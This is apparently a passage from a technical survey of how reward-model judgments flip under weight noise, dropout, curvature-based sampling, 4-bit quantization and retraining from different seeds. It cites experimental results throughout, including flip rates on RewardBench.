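| Variance inversely proportional to curvature | 0.10 and 1.00 | near 0 | 42% |

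Adding equal noise to each weight reveals some of the fragility, but the steep first weight uses up most of the tolerance, so the noise on the second weight has to stay small. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size reveals none of the fragility, because the second weight is small and receives little noise, however poorly the data determine it.

### Random noise and dropout

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, apply roughly equal noise to a trained adapter. They first rewrite the product BA so that B separates into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. They then add normally distributed noise to A, dividing it in each direction by that direction's singular value. Multiplying by B cancels the division, so noise of the same size σ reaches the full weight matrix in every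 direction the adapter controls. The result therefore doesn't depend on how training split the scale between A and B.

A binary search then finds the largest σ that keeps performance on an "anchor" dataset within a set tolerance. The anchor can be part of the training data. The researchers allowed a relative change of 0.3 percent in the average negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of loss, or 1 percent in accuracy. For a reward model, the obvious anchor would be a set of preference pairs.

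The method requires no further training and no gradients. Its main computation at run time is passing each new input through the network once per noisy copy, and the researchers used ten copies. It applies the same σ to all adapter layers and keeps the original model fixed.

Dropout is an even simpler source of noise. *Bernoulli dropout* sets each weight or unit to zero with probability p, and *Gaussian dropout* multiplies it by a random number with mean 1 and variance α. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and runs the model several times to produce a range of predictions. It doesn't limit the loss, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from perturbed copies that perform worse. The dropout study therefore counts only copies whose loss stays within a tolerance.

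The study also gives bounds on how much dropout can raise the loss. For a network with K layers of weights and a largest layer of width M, the bound for Gaussian dropout contains the factor (Mα + 1)^K − 1, which grows exponentially with depth. If Mα is 1, the factor is 3 for two layers but more than 4 billion for 32. The bound is too loose to help with a deep reward model, so a developer would have to measure the loss of each copy.

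The networks for the six financial and medical datasets had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The researchers generated 100 copies at each dropout setting, and accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original. Gaussian dropout produced a model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, and mostly revealed more disagreement at the same loss. The researchers also perturbed YOLOv3, an object detector that draws boxes around people in photographs. Copies whose average precision differed by at most half a percent drew noticeably different boxes around the same people and assigned them different confidence levels.

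Dropout's advantage over retraining may not hold for large models. The researchers warn that in a very large network, dropout may explore only models close to the original and do worse than retraining. They suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each resulting model.

Gaussian dropout is an example of the proportional noise in the table. It has the advantage that rescaling two adjacent layers no longer changes the result, because the noise scales with the weights. But it doesn't account for how well the data determine each weight. Both judgments in the two-feature example depend on a weight times a feature difference of 0.5, so dropout makes them look equally stable.

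### Searching for a flip

A tester can also search for the weight change that moves a particular judgment the most, rather than perturbing weights at random. Hsu and Calmon do this with *adversarial weight perturbation*. For each case and each possible label, they adjust the weights step by step to raise the model's score for that label, and stop when the overall loss exceeds the limit. For a reward model's judgment, this takes two searches, one for the highest margin within the loss limit and one for the lowest. If the two margins have opposite signs, the judgment depends on the choice of model.

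They summarise the spread of predictions on a case with a quantity they call Rashomon Capacity. Each model m in the set gives a probability distribution h_m over the c possible labels. Let q be a compromise distribution and let D(h_m ‖ q) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly q approximates h_m. Then

C = max over P, min over q, of the average of D(h_m ‖ q) when models are drawn with weights P,

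and the Rashomon Capacity is 2^C. In words, C is how badly the best possible compromise fits when the models carry the weights that make compromise hardest. The capacity is 1 if all the models agree exactly and c if every label has some model that is certain of it.

Capacity distinguishes a real conflict from a near tie, which a plain count of flips does not. Suppose one model gives answer A a 51 percent chance of being preferred and another gives it 49 percent. The judgment flips, but the capacity is about 1.0002. If the probabilities are instead 90 and 10 percent, the capacity is about 1.44.

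Hsu and Calmon also prove that the capacity of a case depends on at most c models, where c is the number of classes, however large the Rashomon set is. For a reward model's judgment, two are enough. This is why a targeted search works better than random sampling, which mostly finds models that agree. On datasets about income, reoffending and school mathematics scores, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, their search found higher capacities than retraining 100 networks from different starting weights did.

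Adversarial perturbation requires a separate optimization for every case. In the dropout study, it found the most disagreement of all the methods, but took about 1,100 to 5,300 times as long per model as Gaussian dropout on the datasets where the researchers timed both.

The loss is an average over many examples, and a network with billions of weights can change its answer on one pair while hardly affecting the others. A targeted search may therefore be able to reverse almost any single judgment, in which case knowing only whether a judgment can be reversed would be useless for deciding which ones to check.

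The increase in loss needed for a flip is more informative. When the loss is a quadratic function of the weights with curvature matrix H, the smallest increase that brings the margin m to zero is m² / (2g′H⁻¹g), where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. In the two-feature example, this is 50 for the pair that differs on the well-determined feature and 0.02 for the other. The formula equals half the square of |m| / √(g′Σg) when the noise covariance Σ is H⁻¹. Under this approximation, judgments that need a smaller increase in loss to flip are also more likely to flip under random noise with that covariance.

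### Using the curvature of the loss

Two methods use the curvature of the training loss to set the direction of the noise in weight space. Both get the curvature from the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. In large networks, the loss curves sharply in a few of these directions and is almost flat in many others.

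*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) proposes moving the weights only along directions in which the loss is flat. The method removes the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in the m steepest directions and uses the length of the remainder as the score. This score is proportional to the prediction's standard deviation under equal noise in the flat directions, which is √(g′Σg) with Σ set to zero in the steep directions. For a reward model, g would be the gradient of the margin.

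To test whether this predicts the effect of retraining, they trained 20 networks from different seeds on each of four small datasets. For every test case, they compared the average score with the spread of the 20 predictions. The correlations were 0.50, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.87. Calculations made close to one trained model can therefore help predict how much independently trained models will disagree, at least for small networks and tabular data.

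The result depends on m, the number of steep directions removed. If m is too low, the remaining space still includes directions that the data constrain, and predictions look more fragile than they are. If m is too high, the method also removes flat directions and misses some fragility.

A high m also takes a lot of storage, because each direction contains one number for every weight in the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single direction takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The researchers used 3,000 directions for one image classifier, and storing that many for the 7-billion-parameter model would take 42 terabytes. But the directions only have to be found once, and after that each new case needs little more than its gradient.

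The same team tested local ensembles on photographs of celebrities in which a spurious feature matched the label perfectly during training. For instance, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. They measured how well the score picked out test images that broke the pattern, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better of two versions of the method reached 0.77 for sex and glasses and 0.68 for sex and hats, but only 0.52 and 0.58 when the label was attractiveness. The classifiers got at least 90 percent of the pattern-breaking images wrong in all four setups, so a shortage of errors does not explain the lower scores.

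The *Laplace approximation* uses every direction but gives each a variance inversely proportional to its curvature. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the training data and a prior assumption about the weights together define a probability distribution over possible weights, the posterior. The method replaces this distribution with a normal one, centred on the trained weights, that has the same curvature at its peak. Its covariance matrix is

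Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and λ expresses how strongly the prior holds weights near zero. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and a negligible λ, this gives the standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.0 used earlier.

Using the inverse curvature also corrects for rescaling. When a weight grows by a factor of 10 and its neighbour shrinks to compensate, the margin's gradient with respect to the first weight falls by a factor of 10 and the curvature by a factor of 100. The ratio g²/h, which determines that weight's contribution to the variance, stays the same. The λ term makes this cancellation inexact because it penalises the raw size of the weights.

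Madras and colleagues argue that the method works poorly when the data don't determine a prediction. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so its inverse is infinite and only λ keeps the variance finite. λ, an assumption about the weights, then largely determines how fragile a judgment looks. Local ensembles avoid dividing by the curvature, but they require a cutoff between steep and flat directions.

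A full Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have 7 billion rows and columns. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the Laplace approximation only to adapter weights, in a method called Laplace-LoRA. Even 6 million adapter weights are too many for a full matrix, so they approximate the curvature of each layer separately by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of these is still about as large as the original weight matrix, so they compress it. They use the g′Σg formula to compute the output variance without sampling weights.

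On six common-sense reasoning tasks, the method made the model's confidence match its accuracy considerably better. The researchers also tried a version that requires less computation because it uses only the adapter weights at the output layer. This version would be simple for a reward model, since the gradient at that layer is a difference between internal states, but it would miss uncertainty about how earlier layers turn the text into those states.

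*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes two practical drawbacks of Laplace-LoRA, the memory it needs for the curvature matrices and the backpropagation it requires at test time. Laplace-LoRA also needs a trained adapter. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids training one by applying the same kind of curvature approximation to a fixed model.

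### Sampling weights near the solution

It is also possible to explore the low-loss region without calculating its curvature. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, draw weights from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −βL(w) ) × exp( −(γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ),

where L is the training loss and w* the trained weights. The first factor makes high-loss weights unlikely and the second keeps the samples near the original model. To draw them, the researchers start at w* and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss or moves back towards w*, plus a random jolt. If the loss were exactly quadratic, with its minimum at w*, the samples would have the covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹, which is nearly the same as the Laplace approximation. Real samples follow the actual loss, including any bends that a quadratic curve would miss.

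At each sampled set of weights, the researchers record the loss on every input. The *loss kernel* is the table of covariances between these losses. Its diagonal shows how much the loss on each input varies, and the other entries show which inputs' losses rise and fall together.

The team first tested the kernel on a small transformer that had learned two unrelated tasks, addition and division modulo 97. Losses on problems of the same type varied together, while the covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero. The team then applied the kernel to an image classifier and 10,000 photographs. Pictures of related things, such as different dog breeds, tended to have correlated losses, although the method had no access to the category hierarchy the researchers used to check the result.

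For reward models, recording margins would make more sense than recording losses. A pair's loss hardly changes while the margin is large and favours the answer that people chose, so the loss can miss changes in the margin. Margins also require no human labels. To first order, the covariance between the margins on pairs i and j is gᵢ′Σgⱼ, the same formula as before with two gradients instead of one.

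Unlike individual flip probabilities, these covariances would show whether fragile judgments move together. If 50 of them do, they may depend on a single unsettled feature, and a few new training examples might settle them all. If they move independently, each may need its own examples.

A related method can help locate the source of the variation inside the network. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of sampling on a 3-million-parameter language model, but varied the weights of one attention head at a time. It measured how the overall loss varied together with the loss on each word or word fragment. Different heads gave distinct patterns. The results barely correlated with the ordinary loss on the same fragments, so the method was measuring something other than how hard the text was to predict.

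Sampling takes a lot of computation. The kernel for the 10,000 photographs took three hours on four A100 chips, though the same samples can be reused for any number of comparisons. The results depend on γ, and therefore on a raw distance between weights, despite the problems with such distances. Adam and colleagues also stress that the method is deliberately local. It describes the neighbourhood of one trained model, so it will miss any disagreement with equally good models elsewhere.

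### Comparing the methods on adapters

Samplawski and colleagues compared several of these methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the random noise of Shi and colleagues all used ten versions of the adapter. They were similarly slow because each version needs its own pass through the network, but the passes ran one after another, so peak memory was about the same as for a single model. Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory, an amount that grew quickly with model size, and its performance was inconsistent across datasets.

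On Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions with training sets of several sizes, the uncertainty methods outperformed ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce, but all the methods performed about equally well with the largest training sets. The uncertainty methods could still help a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, because their advantage probably depends on how many of those comparisons bear on a particular kind of judgment. For an unusual moral question, there may be only a handful.

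Temperature scaling, a much simpler technique, often matched confidence to accuracy as well as the others did. It divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number, which developers choose using a separate set of labelled examples. For a reward model, this would shrink or stretch every margin by the same factor. It could make the stated probabilities more accurate on average, but it would assign the same confidence to two judgments with the same margin, even if one had a flip probability near zero and the other 42 percent. Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify fragile judgments. A better test is whether the method can separate reliable from unreliable judgments among those with similar margins.

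## How many judgments flip when a reward model's weights are rounded?

Developers often round a reward model's weights before using it, so that it takes less memory and less computation to score answers. Researchers can use this rounding to test weight-fragility by scoring the same pairs before and after it and counting how many judgments flip. They don't have to retrain the model or decide how much noise to add.

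### What 4-bit rounding does to the weights

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so 4-bit methods divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the values evenly. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) used groups of 64 weights and set the step between values to the group's largest absolute weight divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. In the paper's two small language models, the typical rounding error was about a ninth the size of a typical weight.

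Other methods are designed to degrade the model less with the same number of bits. NF4 spaces its allowed values more closely near zero, where most weights lie. FP4 uses a 4-bit floating-point format. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original.

Rounding is a natural experiment in small weight changes because nobody chooses the errors with a particular judgment in mind. But one rounding produces only one altered model, in which a judgment either flips or doesn't, so it can't show how likely the judgment on a single pair is to flip. Rounding can also change the weights enough to make the model worse. In the smaller of Khan and colleagues' models, which has 0.6 billion parameters, round-to-nearest at 4 bits lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 14 points, while at 6 bits it didn't lower accuracy at all.

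### Earlier findings in other models

*An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reported that rounding could change many of an image classifier's predictions while hardly affecting its accuracy. At moderate precision, most of the predictions that changed had low confidence and were often wrong before rounding.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in language models and coined the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. Across six rounding methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

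Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, which is odd because a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. On a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's lead, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 70B had an average lead of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and they typically changed about twice as often as right ones, or more.

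As in the earlier ten-case example, equal accuracy sets only a loose limit on the number of flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models that are each right on 60 percent of cases may be right together on as few as 20 percent of them.

### The count for reward models

Shewale and colleagues counted flips in eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from the GRM family. They rounded the models' weights with NF4, FP4, GPTQ and INT4-RTN (a form of round-to-nearest), testing 30 combinations of model and method. They compared each rounded model with its 16-bit original on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In each pair, one answer is known to be better.

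Rounding the weights flipped between 1.1 and 12.3 percent of judgments. The table shows some of the results for the Skywork models, which the researchers built from Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 language models.

| Model | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Judgments flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 258 | 110 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | NF4 | −2.08 | 133 | 71 | 6.8% |
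| Llama 1B | GPTQ | −4.22 | 200 | 74 | 9.2% |
| Llama 1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 60 | 59 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3B | INT4-RTN | −0.34 | 50 | 40 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 21 | 15 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPTQ | −0.10 | 18 | 15 | 1.1% |

Rounding the Llama 1B model's weights to NF4 flipped 119 of its 2,985 judgments, but its accuracy only went from 88.41 to 88.38 percent. The original model was right on about 2,639 pairs and wrong on about 346, and rounding flipped 2.3 percent of the right judgments and 17 percent of the wrong ones. Almost equal numbers flipped in each direction because the wrong judgments, though far fewer, were much easier to reverse.

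The highest flip rate, 12.3 percent, overstates weight-fragility. It occurred in a setting where the smallest model also lost 5 points of accuracy, so some of those judgments flipped because rounding made the model less accurate overall. In the 17 of 30 combinations where accuracy fell by less than one point, 1.1 to 5.0 percent of judgments flipped.

The size of the rounding errors does not reliably predict how many judgments flip. In the Llama 1B layers that the team checked, GPTQ changed the outputs only about a third as much as INT4-RTN did, yet it flipped 9.2 percent of the model's judgments, while INT4-RTN flipped 7.0 percent.

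The team also tested three generative judges, whose flip rates ranged from 4.8 to 37.6 percent. The margins came from raw scores, so randomness in generating an answer did not affect the comparison. That randomness can be large in ordinary use. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons 50 times with two OpenAI models, without changing the weights, and reports an average flip rate of 13.6 percent.

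### Larger models and harder pairs

Within the Qwen3 models, the share of judgments that flipped under NF4 fell from 6.8 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.2 percent at 8 billion, a reduction by a factor of more than five. Changing the rounding method altered a model's flip rate by a factor of at most 2.3. These results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of rounding method, although Shewale and colleagues, who reported them, write the opposite.

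Larger models were steadier partly because rounding moved their margins less, but more because their margins were wider. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the standard deviation of the change in margin fell by about 30 percent, from 1.31 to 0.92. The margins themselves were about 2.4 times as spread out in the largest model, so as a fraction of that spread, the standard deviation of the change fell from 0.34 to 0.10.

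A larger model was also steadier in an earlier noise test. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to recover a reward model from each. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the accuracy of the smaller reward model but not the larger one. The paper does not make clear whether they added the noise to the weights or the scores.

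The same test shows that stability under noise can be misleading. Joselowitz and colleagues also recovered reward models from language models whose toxicity training had failed, and noise did not affect these either. One of them gave toxic texts an average score of 406 and other texts 407, classified every text as non-toxic, and was right half the time. Noise can hardly lower the accuracy of a model that gives every text the same label.

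In the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, rounding flipped judgments most often on hard pairs. The flip rate reached 12 to 13 percent on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise which answer follows the instructions, and stayed in the low single digits on easy chat pairs.

RewardBench covers many kinds of question, so its flip rate does not measure how often value judgments flip. The closest evidence on value judgments comes from language models answering questions about social groups. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, rounded ten language models in five ways and compared their answers on 13 datasets. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped on two multiple-choice tests, and 21 percent flipped on a free-text test. The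 21 percent figure is less certain because another language model decided which texts were harmful.

The averages also hid differences between groups. Bias against some groups rose by as much as 18.6 percent after rounding, while bias against others fell by as much as 14.1 percent.

Answers flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time when the model was very uncertain and, on most datasets, less than 2 percent of the time when it was confident. This agrees with the results for reward models. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models. Perhaps size widens the margins more on questions with a clear right answer than on contested ones. If so, a large reward model's low flip rate on RewardBench would be a poor guide to how often its value judgments flip.

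### A single noise scale for all pairs

Shewale and colleagues describe rounding as noise added to the margin. They assume that the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which gives

flip probability = Φ( −|m| / σ ).

This formula simplifies the earlier one for the flip probability by replacing √(g′Σg), a standard deviation that differs from pair to pair, with σ, a single number for each combination of model and rounding method. The researchers measure σ as the standard deviation, over many pairs, of the change in margin after rounding.

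If σ is 0.5, a judgment with a margin of 0.25 has a 31 percent chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 1 has a 2.3 percent chance. The judgment in the father's diagnosis example, with a margin of 0.3, would have a 27 percent chance.

The researchers call margins smaller than 2σ the *vulnerability window*. In each of the 30 combinations, at least 89 percent of flips fell within it, but most judgments in the window did not flip. For the Qwen3 0.6B model under NF4, the window contained 1,682 of 6,765 comparisons, and 251 of those (15 percent) flipped. For the 8B model it contained 471, and 10 percent flipped. Checking every judgment in the window would find most of the flips, but at least four in five of the judgments checked would not have flipped.

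The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, even when the researchers estimated σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and tested it on the other half. For the Llama 3B model under NF4, it predicted that 5.2 percent of the test pairs would flip, and 2.1 percent did. For generative judges it sometimes predicted too few. It predicted that INT4-RTN would flip 23.6 percent of the weakest judge's verdicts, but 37.6 percent flipped, partly because verdicts flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normally distributed noise would almost never reverse them.

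Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, give a bound that requires no normal distribution. They study search systems that repeatedly ask which of two stored items is closer to a query, using rounded descriptions of the items. A comparison can flip only if its error is at least as large as its margin. For any threshold τ, therefore,

P(flip) ≤ P(margin ≤ τ) + P(|error| ≥ τ).

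If 5 percent of margins are below 1 and 1 percent of errors are above 1, at most 6 percent of comparisons can flip.

Both terms matter, so a rounding method that preserves distances more accurately can still flip more comparisons. In one of Xiao and Cao's datasets, rotating the data before rounding raised the correlation between rounded and exact distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but the share of nearest-neighbour comparisons that flipped also rose, from 5.8 to 8.8 percent. Without the rotation, the errors in the two distances being compared were more strongly correlated, so more of the error cancelled.

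### From flipped pairs to different answers

Rounding that flips 4 percent of judgments on separate pairs can change a much larger share of best-of-N selections. Shewale and colleagues gave the Llama 1B model and its NF4 version the same 1,000 mathematics problems, with 64 candidate answers to each. The two versions selected different candidates on 50.3 percent of the problems. In nearly a third of these cases, at least one version had a tie for first place. If those cases are not counted as differences, the share falls to 34.5 percent. The best few of 64 answers are likely to have similar scores, so a small change in the margins between them can change which one is selected.

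Most of these changes did not affect the final result, which differed on only 4.5 percent of problems. The original model's selections were right 0.8 percentage points more often, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. Five other combinations of model and method showed the same pattern, with different selections on 15 to 66 percent of problems and different final results on 3 to 10 percent.

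When rounding changes which answer a reward model selects, the change may matter less in mathematics than in other subjects, because dozens of differently worded solutions can reach the same correct result. But advice about a family secret has no final result to compare, so selecting a different answer may change the advice itself.

The researchers also tested whether the reward models could be fooled by persuasive wrong solutions to 1,260 mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote three such solutions, which a program confirmed were wrong, and the reward models had to rank the correct solution first. INT4-RTN raised the Qwen3 0.6B model's failure rate from 5.9 to 10.5 percent. Across the four tested Skywork models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, it turned 146 correct selections wrong and 54 wrong ones correct. Nearly half of the harmful changes came from the 0.6B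 model, and the 8B model showed no clear effect.

Rounding to NF4 made the Skywork models easier to fool but the GRM models harder to fool, with 13 harmful changes and 41 helpful ones. A stronger adversary reduced the effect of rounding, because its solutions often fooled the 16-bit model too. Rounding does the most damage when the wrong answer already scores almost high enough to win.

If most flips have small margins, a system can score everything with a rounded model and re-score only the close calls with a better one. Shewale and colleagues scored 32 candidates per problem with the 0.6B model, rounded with INT4-RTN. They then used the 16-bit 8B model to re-score the leader and every candidate within 0.5σ of it, about a quarter of the candidates. Accuracy rose from 80.0 to 81.5 percent, at an estimated 52 percent lower cost than scoring everything with the 8B model, which gave 81.8 percent.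 Re-scoring with the 16-bit version of the 0.6B model instead recovered 0.79 of the 0.99 points lost to rounding.

A simpler rule did at least as well. *Top-k* re-scores the k highest-scoring candidates on every problem and ignores σ. With the same amount of re-scoring, its accuracy was 0.35 points higher than the margin rule's. It matched the 8B model's own selection on 59.5 percent of problems, compared with 56.1 percent for the margin rule and 36.5 percent for re-scoring at random. Both rules work down the ranking from the leader. The only difference is that the margin rule re-scores more candidates on problems where the top scores are close together, which did not improve accuracy here.

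### Does fragility say more than a small margin?

The single-σ formula divides every margin by the same number, so ranking judgments by flip probability is the same as ranking them by margin. If the formula is right, the fragile judgments are the ones with small margins, and finding them doesn't require perturbing the model, because a single run of the original model gives every margin.

The held-out audits in *The Vulnerability Window* confirm that the margin is a strong predictor of which judgments flip. When each RewardBench judgment that flipped was paired with each one that didn't, the flipped judgment had the smaller margin in 92.7 percent of pairs. On the adversarial problems, the figure was 98.1 percent. Much of this accuracy comes from judgments with very wide margins, which are easy to recognise as safe. It is harder to tell from the margin which of the close judgments will flip.

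The normal distribution added little predictive value beyond the margin. The researchers measured flips on 200 RewardBench pairs and used them to predict the overall flip rate on new pairs. The σ formula was off by 2.35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.99 for assuming that the new pairs would flip at the same rate as the 200, and 0.96 for a logistic curve fitted to the margins. When the researchers measured flips on all of RewardBench and predicted the rate on the adversarial problems, assuming the same rate was off by 3.40 points, the σ formula by 0.59, and the logistic curve by 0.33. The methods that use margins carried over better because margins reflect how many pairs with small margins the new data contain.

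None of this tests whether a separate σ for each pair would help. In the earlier model with two features, two judgments had the same margin of 0.5, but one had almost no chance of flipping and the other had a 42 percent chance. If this also happens in real reward models, perturbing the weights would provide information that the margin does not.

Some details of the results suggest that σ varies between pairs. After the researchers allowed for a general shrinking or shifting of the margins, the remaining noise had heavier tails than a normal distribution in all 16 combinations for which they list this measure. A mixture of pairs with small and large σ would produce heavy tails, though other kinds of noise would too. If close pairs had less noise than average, that could also explain the excess of predicted flips. Two similar answers tend to have a small margin and similar internal states,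 so a change in the weights would move their scores together.

Another result bears on whether flips reveal errors that margins miss. For the Llama 1B model under NF4, the formula used the margins of held-out comparisons to predict 86 flips from right to wrong, but there were only 41. It predicted 42 flips from wrong to right, and there were 49. Right judgments therefore flipped about half as often as their margins implied, and wrong ones slightly more often. If this holds for right and wrong judgments with equal margins, a flip is evidence of error beyond what the small margin already provides. But the difference could also come from a fault in the formula, since right judgments probably have wider margins even within the window, and the formula may overpredict flips most at those margins. NF4 also seems to have shifted this model's margins slightly towards the right answer.

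Xiao and Cao tested a limited form of variable σ in vector search, letting it differ between six ranges of margin. This changed the correlation between predicted and measured flip rates across 24 combinations of dataset and rounding method by at most 0.002. However, their test concerns overall flip rates, and a σ that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish two comparisons with the same margin.

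A direct test would take little work, because Shewale and colleagues released their scores for the same pairs under several rounding methods. One could measure how much each pair's margin varies across three of the methods, then check whether the pairs that varied more were more likely to flip under the fourth than pairs with similar margins that varied less.

### Two equally strong preferences

An experiment on a language model comes closer to showing that preferences of equal strength can differ in fragility. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. They told one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to love pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained other copies on those numbers, with no mention of pandas. When asked for a favourite animal, these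 copies gave "panda" an average probability of 53 to 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for copies trained on numbers from a neutral model.

Rounding to 4 bits could strengthen or weaken the preference, depending on the rounding method. HQQ raised the probability of "panda" to between 61 and 67 percent, while NF4 lowered it to between 28 and 30 percent, although the two methods' errors differed in size by only about 4 percent. The neutral copies stayed near 17 percent under both. The gap between the panda-trained and neutral copies, which measures the preference, grew to about 1.3 times its original size under HQQ and shrank to about 0.3 times under NF4.

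To test whether the arrangement of HQQ's errors mattered, the researchers shuffled them within each group of 64 weights. Every error kept its size, but the strength of the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original across four shuffles.

They also trained copies on ordinary text that openly expressed the love of pandas, and stopped when the probability of "panda" reached about 51 percent, so that the two kinds of copy looked much the same before rounding. Across the rounding methods, the openly taught preference stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 times its original strength, while the subliminal one ranged from 0.27 to 1.40 times. The shuffled errors changed the openly taught preference more, down to 0.64 times its original strength, but still less than they changed the subliminal one.

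This result is what we would expect if each judgment had its own σ, because the original model's answers did not reveal which preference was fragile. Subliminal training took 342 steps and open training only 9, so the subliminal copies' weights had moved further from the original model's. Masud and Shefa acknowledge that this might explain the difference, rather than how the copies learned the preference. They tested one model and one harmless preference, and no reward models.

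Even if σ varies between pairs, measuring it is only useful if pairs that are fragile under one perturbation tend to be fragile under others. The evidence from Khan and colleagues is mixed. They studied a different kind of fragility, how often each multiple-choice answer changed when the options were reordered, and compared the results across altered copies of the same model. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the results from two copies with equal amounts of random noise had a correlation of only 0.15, but the noise had also lowered both copies' accuracy by more than 10 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which lost less than 6 points of accuracy when rounded to 4 bits, the correlation between the original and the rounded copy was 0.64.

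## What changes when a reward model is retrained from another seed or base model?

Rounding slightly changes a finished reward model, while retraining replaces it with a different one. How much the new model differs depends on how far back in training the developer starts. Changing the seed for fine-tuning, the training on preference data, leaves the *base model* (the language model that a reward model starts from) as it was. Changing the seed for pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, produces a new base model from the same recipe. A developer can also start from another company's base model, which usually differs in its design and training text too.

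### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured the effects of both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and which part of a text collection each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models are small and old by current standards, but pretraining is so expensive that few teams could repeat the experiment with a recent model.

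In one task, the reward models learned which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. In another, they learned which of two assistant replies was more helpful. In the third, they learned from labelled examples whether a summary was consistent with its source.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its responses compare, which makes scores from different models hard to combine. For the two preference tasks, the team therefore added a penalty of η(r₁ + r₂)² to the loss on each pair, where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and η is a small number. This keeps the scores centred near zero.

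The 25 models in each group scored nearly the same on the usual test. The largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on summaries and 69.2 percent on helpfulness. At every size, the standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 0.8 points on both tasks.

To test whether the reward models also agreed on the best answer, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from a language model and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. The table shows how often two reward models disagreed.

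| Task and model size | 2 answers, same pretraining seed | 2 answers, different pretraining seeds | 16 answers, same pretraining seed | 16 answers, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 11.5% | 19.5% | 38.0% | 59.4% |
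| Helpfulness, 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 58.7% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 56.4% |

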